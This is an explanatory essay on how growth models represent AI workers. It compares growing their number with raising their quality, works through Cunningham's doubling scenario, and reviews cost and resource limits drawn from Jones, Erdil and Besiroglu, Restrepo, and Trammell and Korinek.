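# The number of AI workers and how capable they are in models of economic growth

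## Labour in growth models: how many workers and how good they are

Models of economic growth explain how much an economy produces from its inputs, chiefly labour, capital and knowledge. Economists who study advanced AI often add it to these models as extra labour, where one AI worker is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human on the tasks in question. The number of AI workers can increase, or each one can become more capable, either by doing its tasks better or by doing tasks that earlier systems could not do at all. Some models fix ability at the human level and let only the number grow, while others are mostly about ability. A few standard tools show when that choice matters, and economists built nearly all of them for human workers.

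### The production function

The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, meaning everything that lets an economy produce more from the same capital and labour. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) uses this function for a thought experiment that treats AI simply as extra labour.

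With an exponent on labour of about two thirds, one per cent more labour raises output by about two thirds of a per cent. In a competitive economy, the exponent also equals the labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers. A fixed exponent is a tolerable approximation because the labour share in industrial economies has stayed roughly constant over the long run. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) lists this constancy among the basic regularities of modern growth.

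If labour doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. Output per worker falls by about a fifth, because twice as many people share the same machines. With eight times the labour, output is only four times as large.

Doubling both labour and capital does double output, which economists call constant returns to scale. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains this by replication. An identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, will produce as much as the first, and nobody has to invent its design again.

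In practice capital does not stand still while labour grows, since people invest part of the extra output. Rearranging the function shows where this leads:

Y = A^(3/2) · (K/Y)^(1/2) · L

If the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level, output ends up proportional to labour. According to Jones, that ratio has been very steady in the United States since 1950. Doubling the workforce therefore raises output by 59 per cent at first and 100 per cent eventually, and how long this takes depends on how fast people can build capital. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point when they compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough capital to match the larger workforce.

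### Efficiency units

So far L has looked like a head count. Economists usually treat it as a product instead:

L = number of workers × quality of each worker

Effective labour is the number of workers multiplied by their quality, and it is measured in efficiency units. A hundred workers of quality 2 supply as much effective labour as two hundred workers of quality 1, so the production function gives the same output for both.

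Official statistics already split human labour in this way. According to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour input in American private business outside farming grew by 1.1 per cent in 2025. Hours worked grew by 0.4 per cent and "labour composition", the bureau's term for changes in the make-up of the workforce, grew by 0.6 per cent (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). More than half of the growth in labour input therefore came from growth in measured quality.

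To get these numbers, the bureau sorts hours by workers' age, education and sex, then weights each group by its share of the total wage bill. If an hour of work moves from a group that earns $20 an hour to one that earns $40, total hours stay the same but labour input rises. Composition is the growth in weighted labour minus the growth in unweighted hours.

We can check the exponent of two thirds against figures in the same release. Capital input grew by 2.7 per cent in 2025, and labour and capital combined grew by 1.7 per cent, which implies a weight on labour of a little over 0.6.

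Pay is an imperfect proxy for ability. Labour composition rose by 2.8 per cent in 2020 because businesses laid off less skilled workers during the pandemic, even though the workers who kept their jobs had not suddenly improved. It then fell by 0.8 per cent in 2021 as the economy reopened. Conversely, if forty-year-old graduates get better at their work while the mix of groups stays the same, the gain is counted in total factor productivity instead of labour. The method also does not carry over directly to AI workers, which cannot be grouped by age or schooling.

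Over longer periods, schooling has been the main measured source of worker quality. Average education in the United States rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. A common estimate is that each extra year makes a worker 5 to 7 per cent more productive. Income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes about half a percentage point of that to rising education.

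Efficiency units are convenient, but they assume that enough weak workers can always replace a strong one. That is nearly true for digging a ditch but much less plausible for difficult research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption to model the number and abilities of AI researchers separately.

### The elasticity of substitution

When work consists of several tasks, it matters how easily more of one can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures this. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent. A high elasticity means firms can easily replace one input with the other.

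Take a newsletter business with two tasks, drafting and checking, each of equal weight. Write X₁ and X₂ for the amount of each task done and σ for the elasticity. A standard formula for output is

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The business starts with 10 units of each task and produces 10 units of output. Then AI takes over the drafting and doubles it to 20, while checking stays at 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to about 13.3. The figures are those of *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper whose worked example pairs technology with human labour. The differences become much larger if drafting keeps growing:

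| Elasticity of substitution | Drafting 20, checking 10 | Drafting 100, checking 10 | Drafting 1,000, checking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 50.5 | 434 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 15 | 55 | 505 |

The elasticity hardly matters for a single doubling, as long as it is above zero, but it matters more than anything else in the formula for a hundredfold increase. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never reach 20, however many drafts the AI writes, because the 10 units of checking become a bottleneck. Output has such a ceiling at any elasticity below one, and has none at one or above.

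The production function at the start of this section has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and labour. Measured values tend to be lower. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an American estimate of 0.5 to 0.7, but warns that it describes traditional capital, not AI. Trammell and Korinek also take the present value to be at most one. Their central question is whether AI will let capital replace labour closely enough for capital alone to drive growth.

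### How research labour produces ideas

Labour also affects growth through A, because some people work on new ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the spreadsheet program once. One researcher's discovery can therefore raise output across the economy.

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce would produce permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that this did not fit the record of industrial economies and proposed a modified model. In the notation of his 2021 paper, the central equation is

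growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas and R is research labour. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery, because some of them find the same things. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero, each advance increases the research labour needed for the next proportional advance.

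The evidence for a positive β is strong. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared research effort with productivity growth in the United States from the 1930s onwards. Effort rose by a factor of 23 but growth did not rise, so research productivity (growth per unit of effort) fell by a factor of 41. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s.

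These "researchers" are also efficiency units. For the economy-wide figure, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research and similar intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, so a researcher who costs twice as much counts as two. The factor of 23 is the rise in effective research labour, and the number of people doing research may have risen by a different factor.

For the growth rate of A to hold steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. That gives a simple result:

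long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research labour

Jones puts β at around 3 for the whole economy, assuming λ is 1. Research labour must then grow by 3 per cent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 per cent. A one-off jump in research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. If it lifts growth from 1 per cent to 2, half the gain has gone after about 14 years. At the much lower β that Jones calculates for Moore's law, 0.2, losing half the gain would take about two centuries. The gain from adding a fixed number of AI researchers would also fade, but continued growth in their number could prevent this.

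Jones doubts that a fixed number of human researchers could sustain growth by becoming better. Twenty years of education make a researcher more productive by some constant amount, and they do the same for the next generation. Quality would compound only if a student whose parents had twice the human capital learned twice as much per hour, and there is essentially no evidence for that. But this argument depends on each person having to start learning from the beginning.

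### Training a model and running it

AI developers use computing power, or compute, mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by running a learning procedure over large amounts of data, which produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Inference runs the finished model to do work. Tadepalli stresses the difference because most discussion of compute in AI progress concerns training, while the supply of automated researchers depends on inference compute.

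A developer adds a worker by loading a trained model's weights onto more chips. The new copy can do only what the existing copies can do, so it raises the number of workers in the formula for effective labour but not their quality. Training a better model raises the quality, since the developer can then replace every running copy with the improved version. As with the spreadsheet program, the developer pays for the training once, however many copies run, whereas every new doctor has to go through medical school. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed to this advantage in a 2009 answer on the website Edge, noting that each new copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors gathered.

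The number of AI workers can also rise without new chips. If better software halves the compute that a model needs for a given job, the same chips can run twice as many workers, and Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth. But a better model that needs twice the compute per copy halves the number of workers that a fixed stock of chips can support. To a first approximation, inference compute sets how many AI workers there are and training determines how good they are. The division is not exact, because a model that spends more inference compute on one problem can often solve a harder one.

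### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom drew an early version of this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divides AI that far exceeds human intelligence into three forms. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more minds or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the others, so the division concerns what each can do directly.

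The collective form corresponds closely to having more workers, and the quality form to having better ones. Speed falls between the two. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a human a day and needs the result of the previous step. Ten ordinary workers with one such job each finish all ten jobs in ten days, and so does one worker who is ten times as fast. The two arrangements are identical when measured in efficiency units, and for most economic purposes a faster worker can count as several workers.

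The difference between one worker who is ten times as fast and ten ordinary workers matters when someone is waiting for a single job whose steps must be done in order. The fast worker finishes in a day, while the ordinary workers still need ten days because they can't do the steps at the same time. The reading-group guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, and that it avoids the group's communication overhead. One fast mind could also make up for a group's variety of knowledge by trying the different approaches in turn. For research, this probably means less duplication, since a single fast researcher knows what it has already tried. Its speed doesn't shorten steps that happen outside its head, such as a chemical reaction that takes a week.

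## A growth model in which only the number of AI workers changes

The economist Cunningham described the thought experiment in an unfinished draft in April 2026. He asks what would happen if computers could do every task that any human can do, including obscure skills and, through robots, physical work. Economists would call these computers a perfect substitute for labour, because an employer could replace a human with an AI worker in any job and lose nothing. The experiment starts with 100 million AI workers, all in the United States, and their number doubles every year. The starting number is roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips or equivalents Cunningham expects to exist in 2030.

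AI workers in the tenth year are exactly as able as those in the first, so output changes only because there are more of them and because the rest of the economy responds. Cunningham concludes that output would grow by a third each year at first and would soon be doubling every year. His assumptions don't imply the initial growth rate of one third. They do imply that output would eventually double every year, but this takes longer than "soon" suggests.

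### A fixed stock of capital

The American labour force was 170.7 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *The Employment Situation* (2026). If there are 170 million human workers, and the number of AI workers starts at 100 million and doubles every year, total labour is 270 million in the first year, 370 million in the second, 570 million in the third and 970 million in the fourth.

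If capital and technology stay as they are, output changes only through the labour term in the production function, L^(2/3). In the first year it grows by

(370/270)^(2/3) − 1 = 0.23

or 23 per cent. The next two years bring 33 and 43 per cent. Growth speeds up because the number of humans is constant and they make up a shrinking part of the workforce: 63 per cent of it at the start and less than 0.2 per cent after ten years. Total labour therefore comes ever closer to doubling each year, and output growth approaches the 59 per cent that a full doubling brings.

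Cunningham's draft instead states that GDP rises by one third a year when labour doubles, which does not follow from his production function. The error may have come from multiplying labour's 100 per cent growth by capital's exponent instead of labour's, which gives one third. GDP does grow by 33 per cent in the second year, but this is a coincidence, because labour grows by 54 per cent that year, not 100.

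These rates leave out the arrival of the first 100 million AI workers, which would raise output by 36 per cent if it happened overnight. The rates also depend on the model being set in the United States. In a world workforce of several billion people, 100 million AI workers would barely affect the first year's growth, and their number would have to double several more times before they had as large an effect as in the United States.

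### Letting capital grow

Each year the capital stock grows by whatever people invest and shrinks by whatever wears out:

growth rate of K = s · (Y/K) − δ

Here s is the fraction of output that people invest and δ is the fraction of capital that wears out. While output is growing faster than capital, Y/K rises, so capital grows faster and faster until its growth rate matches that of output. From then on the ratio of capital to output is constant, and output doubles every year if labour does.

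The ratio has to fall a long way first. Setting the growth of capital equal to the growth of output, g, gives

K/Y = s / (g + δ)

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) values American fixed assets at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024. Output that year was about $29 trillion, so the ratio of capital to output was a little over 3. Suppose people invest 24 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. An economy growing at 3 per cent then settles at a ratio of 0.24/0.08, or 3, which is close to the actual figure. An economy that doubles every year settles at 0.24/1.05, or about 0.23. (If new capital goes into use as soon as people pay for it, instead of at the start of the next year, the figure is about 0.32.) Either way, the economy would have to produce each dollar of annual output with roughly a tenth of the capital it uses today.

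The table follows this economy year by year, with technology constant.

| Year | AI workers | Output growth, capital fixed | Output growth, capital growing | Capital-output ratio, capital growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | – | – | 2.2 |
| 1 | 200 million | 23% | 26% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 400 million | 33% | 37% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 800 million | 43% | 48% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 54% | 65% | 0.6 |
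| 10 | 102 billion | 59% | 91% | 0.3 |

Investment adds only a few percentage points to growth in the first three years. Growth passes 59 per cent in the fifth year and 90 per cent in the tenth, when there are about 100 billion AI workers and output is about 180 times its level before the first ones arrived. Growth would be unprecedented long before output doubled every year, so Cunningham's broad conclusion still holds, though his "pretty soon" means about a decade with these numbers.

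Output per worker, counting humans and AI together, depends on the square root of the capital-output ratio. As that ratio falls, output per worker drops to about 45 per cent of its old level by the fifth year and 30 per cent by the tenth. In a competitive economy wages fall with it, since a human earns the same as an AI worker that does the same job. Wages recover in Trammell and Korinek's comparison with immigration, but here the number of AI workers doubles every year and capital never catches up, so only better technology could raise wages again.

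In the table, the capital stock grows by 6 per cent in the first year and 24 per cent in the fifth, which may be faster than people could build it. About four fifths of American fixed assets by value are houses, offices, roads and other structures, which take time to build even when money and labour are plentiful.

### New ideas

Cunningham adds research as a further source of growth. In Jones's model, the growth rate of productivity is eventually a fixed multiple of the growth rate of research labour. Cunningham argues that if AI raises the growth of research labour from 5 per cent a year to 100 per cent, productivity growth must also rise by a factor of 20.

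This is nearly right as a statement about the long run. The multiple is λ/β, or about a third for the whole American economy. Research labour growing at 5 per cent a year then supports productivity growth of about 1.6 per cent, and research labour that doubles every year supports about 26 per cent. Because of compounding, productivity growth is 16 times higher in the second case, although research labour growth is 20 times higher. Cunningham also correctly answers an objection based on the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen steeply. The finding implies that the ratio of productivity growth to research labour growth is low but, as he points out, not that it is declining.

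But the ratio holds only once growth has settled at a constant rate, and productivity growth rises gradually after research labour starts to double. In Jones's equation, the current growth rate depends on how many researchers there are now, relative to how hard the next idea is to find, and one doubling of researchers can at most double it. If λ is 1 and β is 3, productivity growth rises from 1.6 per cent a year to about 3 per cent after one year and 5 per cent after two. It takes nearly four years to get halfway to its final rate and about seven to get nine tenths of the way.

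That assumes researchers never duplicate each other's work. The final growth rate depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly growth approaches that rate depends on λ itself. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take a value of 0.2 for λ from reviews of the empirical literature. With that value and the same ratio, every stage takes five times as long, so the halfway point comes after almost nineteen years. Trammell and Korinek note that the data behind the estimate of a third can be used to determine the ratio, but not whether λ and β are both high or both low. The evidence for Cunningham's long-run factor is therefore of very little use in estimating when it would arrive.

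Research labour would also have to double from the start. If a constant share of all workers did research, research labour would grow by 37 per cent in the first year, the same as total labour, and productivity growth would rise even more slowly.

### Paying for AI workers

In Cunningham's arithmetic the AI workers double in number whether or not anyone pays for them. Trammell and Korinek review models in which people have to build the machines that replace labour, using output that they could have consumed or invested elsewhere. The simplest has machines and humans as perfect substitutes:

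Y = A · K + B · L

A is now the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one human. If each machine can build half of another in a year and people reinvest 40 per cent of output, the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year (before wear and tear), with no new ideas and no extra people. Output soon grows at almost the same rate, and human labour's share of income falls towards zero. If technology also raises A, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their number in one year and triple it in the next.

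People would start building such machines well before they were cheap. Using a production function like Cunningham's, Trammell and Korinek derive the price below which a robot that does the work of one human is profitable. With an exponent of one third on capital, that price is twice the amount of capital per worker. The United States had $95.7 trillion of fixed assets at the end of 2025, or about $560,000 for each member of the labour force, so the break-even price is around $1.1 million. The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because robots wear out faster than buildings. Since economic growth raises both wages and capital per worker, robots would eventually become profitable even if their price never fell.

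A profitable AI worker is not necessarily one that transforms the economy, though. Erdil and Besiroglu, both researchers at the institute Epoch AI, ask how cheap AI workers would have to be for output to grow by more than 30 per cent a year, which they call explosive growth. Their production function is Cunningham's with slightly different exponents, 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital, and technology again stays constant. People save a fraction s of output and divide it between AI workers, which cost c dollars each, and other capital. The fastest long-run growth comes from spending 70 per cent of investment on AI workers. To set the level of technology they use American figures for 2019: $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. The growth rate then works out as

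growth rate = 1,262 · s · c^(−0.7)

and it exceeds 30 per cent if

c ≤ s^(10/7) · $150,000

At a saving rate of 20 per cent, which Western countries have often reached, the limit is about $15,000 per AI worker. The formula gives these results for other prices:

| Cost of one AI worker | Long-run growth rate at 20% saving | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 million | 1.5% | 47 years |
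| $150,000 | 6% | 12 years |
| $15,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |
| $4,600 | 69% | 1 year |
| $1,500 | 150% | 5.5 months |

AI workers barely add to growth at the break-even price. For Cunningham's annual doubling to happen, each AI worker must cost about $4,600 or, if each costs $15,000, people must invest 46 per cent of what they produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate of the cost is almost exactly at the limit. Their best guess is that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that AI software could be as efficient as the brain. At 2023 hardware prices, that comes to $15,000 per worker. If the brain instead performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years at the time, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

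Because the central case is so close to the threshold, the simplifications matter. Erdil and Besiroglu ignore wear and tear. They acknowledge that if chips and other capital lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40 per cent. They also leave out robots. A spot-welding robot cost about $100,000, which would be far more than the price of the computing for any AI worker that needed one as a body. Heavy demand might also push up the price of chips.

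Delays in investment matter more than the paper suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu show that when investment lags a few years behind saving, growth falls to around 60 per cent of its former rate, and they regard this effect as small compared with the other uncertainties. But for an economy right at the limit, a lag of about three years cuts growth from 30 per cent to less than 19. They say they don't strongly endorse the calculation. It is stronger evidence that the result depends on price than that the price is already low enough.

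Erdil and Besiroglu also question what the extra output would consist of. Doubling the population can double output because twice as many people consume the same things. If the extra workers are AIs that don't count as consumers, each human must consume twice as much, and without new technology people might run out of things worth buying more of. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection has some merit, but they reply that rich people already consume many times as much as the average person, so raising everyone to that standard would multiply output without any new inventions.

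The growth rate in this model is constant because technology is. If AI workers also do research, the two sources of growth feed each other: more output pays for more AI workers, who find ideas that raise output further. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth then accelerates without limit whenever

λ/β + d > 1

Here d is the returns to scale on the inputs people can build, meaning the percentage by which output rises when all those inputs increase by 1 per cent. With λ/β at 0.32, the condition holds if d is above 0.68. If people can build every input, replication implies that d is 1. The condition fails only if inputs that nobody can make more of account for about a third or more of production.

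### Output that grows in line with compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion from more general assumptions. He describes the economy as a long list of types of work instead of using a particular production function. Humans can do each type, or computers can do it with a fixed amount of computing power. AGI, in his definition, means that this amount is finite for every type of work, however large. For physical work, his measure of compute also includes the energy and resources needed to run machines.

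Some work is essential for growth, and Restrepo calls it bottleneck work. Output cannot rise indefinitely unless the amount of this work also rises or its value goes to infinity. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same. He suggests that hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

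As compute grows, computers end up doing all types of bottleneck work. The reason is that the supply of human labour is limited. If humans alone did some essential task, everything else would expand around it until an extra unit of that task was worth more than the compute needed to do it. Humans may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If all work is essential, output becomes

Y = a · (Q + H)

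where Q is total compute, H is human labour measured by the compute needed to replicate it, and a is a constant. Suppose that replicating an hour of nursing takes 10 units of compute and an hour of bookkeeping takes 2. Someone who can do either should nurse, which saves 10 units for use elsewhere, so an hour of that person's time is worth exactly as much as 10 units of compute. Human labour and compute form a single pool, and doubling the pool doubles every type of work and therefore output.

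In Restrepo's model, labour and machines multiply each other's contribution before AGI and add together afterwards. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, so doubling compute doubles output. In Cunningham's function, doubling labour with capital fixed raises output by 59 per cent. The increase is larger in Restrepo's model because it has no separate stock of buildings and machines that could grow more slowly than compute.

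In the long run, his model also changes only the number of AI workers. The compute needed for each type of work falls as software improves but eventually settles at a final value, after which only the amount of compute grows. Until then, the economy's path can depend on either the number of AI workers or their ability. When compute is scarce, computers take over tasks gradually, starting with the least demanding, and wages move smoothly. When compute is plentiful but AI still cannot do certain tasks, each advance in ability brings sudden automation, and the wages of the people affected can drop suddenly too.

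Restrepo then lets compute do research as well. With his version of Jones's equation (λ equal to 1), the growth rate of output becomes

growth rate of Y = (1 + 1/β) × growth rate of compute

If β is 3 and compute doubles every year, output rises by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Output grows faster than before, but its growth rate stays constant, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates without limit. The results differ mainly because Restrepo takes the growth rate of compute as given, while in Erdil and Besiroglu's model people buy compute with output, so faster output growth makes compute grow faster, which speeds up output growth further. Their assumption seems more natural for an economy in which most income goes to the owners of computers, at least until something other than money limits chip production.

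Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, even though labour's share of income goes to zero. Workers could always separate from the AI economy and produce as they did before, so the market must pay them at least that much. But in the year-by-year table above, wages fall by more than half within five years. Restrepo's argument works when labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, and he warns that it fails if the separated workers have to compete with the AI economy for anything else. In Cunningham's economy, they would have to compete for buildings and machines.

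### Land, energy and minerals

Cunningham accepts that growth must eventually be limited by inputs that nobody can produce, such as land, energy and minerals, but he doesn't estimate how far away those limits are. Restrepo assumes that compute can grow without bound. He cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity could rise from 10^21 operations a second to 10^54, or about 110 doublings, but that estimate doesn't show what the Earth could support in the next few decades.

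Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far the use of land and energy could grow. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so people could build on roughly 67 times as much. Sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy that humanity now uses. Trammell and Korinek put that ratio at more than five thousand. They also doubt that minerals would be a lasting constraint, since the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and people could extract them given enough energy.

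An economy that doubled every year would use up even these large margins quickly, since a factor of 67 is about six doublings and a factor of a thousand is about ten. If each unit of output kept needing as much land as it does now, and the global margin applied to the United States, the economy in the table would run out of land in its ninth year, before its growth rate had reached 90 per cent. Growth at 30 per cent a year could last longer, since a hundredfold expansion takes nearly eighteen years at that rate. In both cases, using land and energy more efficiently would allow growth to continue for longer.

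How sharply growth slows depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one. Natural resources now receive less than 5 per cent of income, and Trammell and Korinek find no clear rise in that share. If the elasticity of substitution is one, the share stays at 5 per cent, and adding land to Cunningham's production function lowers the eventual growth rate only from 100 per cent a year to about 90. Growth slows more when people have to buy the AI workers out of output, because the scarcity of land then also slows the purchase of new workers. In that case, Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 per cent a year would produce growth of 20 per cent. If the elasticity is below one, output has an upper limit at any given level of technology, and the owners of land and energy eventually receive nearly all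 the income.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10 to 33 per cent chance that such inputs prevent growth of 30 per cent a year. The small share of income that goes to resources today gives only limited support to their optimism, because it is measured in economies that have never had to grow sixtyfold on the same land.

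## Why the number can be studied apart, and which objections still apply

Cunningham can calculate output from the number of AI workers alone because of three premises:

1. AI can do every task that any human can do.
2. One copy replaces one human worker, at a rate that stays the same however many copies there are.
3. Copies can multiply without changing in ability.

AI workers then add to the labour term of the production function, and the only remaining unknown is how many there are.

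The premise about copying is the easiest to accept, since every copy of a model is identical. Copying also makes AI unusual as an economic input. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek describes land as the bottleneck for most of history and human labour as the bottleneck since the Industrial Revolution. If people can reproduce labour at will, it is no longer a bottleneck.

Today's AI does not replace humans at a fixed rate, so no single number of AI workers is equal to one human researcher. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes measuring AI agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1 per cent of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

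Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds a steadier ratio of AI cost to human cost over a narrower range. On tasks of a length that frontier models complete about half the time, the models cost about 3 per cent as much as a human, and this share has not risen as the models have improved. The figure covers only successful runs. If failed runs cost the same, each completed task costs about 6 per cent as much as a human, plus the cost of checking which runs succeeded. That is still very cheap, but a whole job also includes longer tasks that the models usually fail.

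### When the number can stand alone

N is the number of AI workers, q is the quality of each, and Z(N, q) is the effective labour they supply together. One can always legitimately hold q fixed and ask how output changes as N grows, but the answer may not hold for AI of a different quality.

The answer carries over only if adding workers has the same proportional effect at every level of quality. If doubling N raises Z by 80 per cent when the workers are mediocre, it must also raise Z by 80 per cent when they are brilliant. This is true for every possible increase in N exactly when

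Z(N, q) = h(N) · m(q)

because m(q) then cancels when we divide effective labour after the increase by effective labour before it. Economists call such a function separable.

The condition holds when AI labor is measured in efficiency units, because Z is then N · q. It also holds if AI workers duplicate some of each other's work, as long as better workers duplicate work to the same degree.

Human workers complicate this a little, because with H humans, total labour in efficiency units is H + N · q, which is not separable. If there are 170 million humans and the number of AI workers doubles from 100 to 200 million, total labour rises by 37 per cent when q is 1, 54 per cent when q is 2 and 85 per cent when q is 10. The early growth rates in Cunningham's scenario therefore depend on quality. But 100 million workers of quality 2 are equivalent to 200 million of quality 1, so when the number doubles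 every year, twice the quality only puts the economy a year ahead. Ten times the quality puts it a little over three years ahead, and the long-run growth rate is the same.

Tadepalli's formula for research output fails the condition much more seriously. Research in this model consists of many tasks, and AI can perform only a share of them, a. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 (Tadepalli's calibration uses 0.61), the formula is

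R = 1 / (a²/X + (1 − a)²/L)

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured by how many humans it would take to do the same work on the tasks AI can perform. The formula applies as long as AI labour is plentiful enough that humans do best to leave those tasks to it. If AI can perform every task, research output is L + X. The table shows how much doubling AI labour adds when there is one unit of human labour.

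| Automated task share | AI labour rises from 10 to 20 | AI labour rises from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 29% |
| 100% | 91% | 99% |

An economist who measured the effect of extra AI workers at a task share of 50 per cent would conclude that their number hardly matters, but at 100 per cent would conclude that research grows almost in proportion to it.

Since inference compute mainly sets the number of AI workers and training compute their quality, a general form for effective research labour is

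Z(H, E · C_inf, E · C_train)

where C_inf is inference compute, C_train is training compute and E is the efficiency of the algorithms. Once training compute is high enough for AI to replace human researchers perfectly, this becomes

Z = H + E · C_inf / c

where c is the compute needed to run one copy. Quality has dropped out, and only the number of copies is left.

E appears twice in the general form. An algorithmic improvement that helps with both training and inference lets a developer run more copies and train better ones. Quality then stays constant only if the developer chooses not to train the better model, so a scenario in which only the number of copies grows is useful for analysis but unlikely to happen.

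Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, treat the two effects separately. More efficient inference lets a developer run more automated researchers, while more efficient training makes those researchers better. To use the same equation for both, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. They also note that existing estimates of the returns to AI research use training efficiency, although inference efficiency corresponds more directly to the size of the workforce.

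Nobody knows the true form of Z. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from humans, both of which economists understand poorly. They hope to avoid the problem by measuring only how strongly AI research currently responds to AI capabilities. This could show whether progress is accelerating now, but the response may change as AI improves.

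### Objections about intelligence and about missing tasks

Cunningham lists seven objections to his own argument. They dispute different parts of it:

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Humans are already near the limits of intelligence | Nothing, since it concerns quality |
| IQ predicts wages only loosely | Nothing, since it concerns quality |
| Some tasks will remain bottlenecks | That AI can do every task |
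| Cheap online labour has had little effect | That the AI workers are good enough |
| Adoption will take decades | The result |
| Regulation will hold AI back | The result |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | The result |

Cunningham attributes the point about the limits of intelligence to the AI researcher François Chollet, and the point about wages to the economist Tyler Cowen. If Chollet is right, AI could never become much better than the best humans, but it could still become far more numerous. Cowen's observation might even support counting workers, because if ability made little difference to what a worker produces, m(q) would be nearly flat and the number of workers would be almost all that mattered. The observation could also mean that employers pay for qualities that IQ tests miss, such as reliability. An AI that lacked those qualities could not do every job, so the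 argument's first premise would be false.

Bottleneck tasks contradict that premise. If AI cannot do a task that limits output, then AGI in Cunningham's sense has not arrived. This is a fair reply, but it is true by definition and leaves open when AI will meet that definition.

*The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu 2023) is a debate about whether AI will ever speed up growth. Clancy, an economist, describes a model in which inventing new technology requires a very large number of tasks, each of which takes 1 per cent more human hours every year. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year and the displaced people move to the remaining ones, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 per cent. Automation could continue this way for a century without speeding up growth, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Besiroglu replies that AI might take over many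 tasks at once, because developers can improve it by adding compute and don't have to design a new machine for each job.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a ten-thousandfold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of 12 per cent a year, below their 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. They think automation would take about 30 to 40 years at the slowest. The same rise would mean average growth of 36 per cent a year over 30 years, or 26 per cent over 40. They expect growth to be fastest near the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones limiting output.

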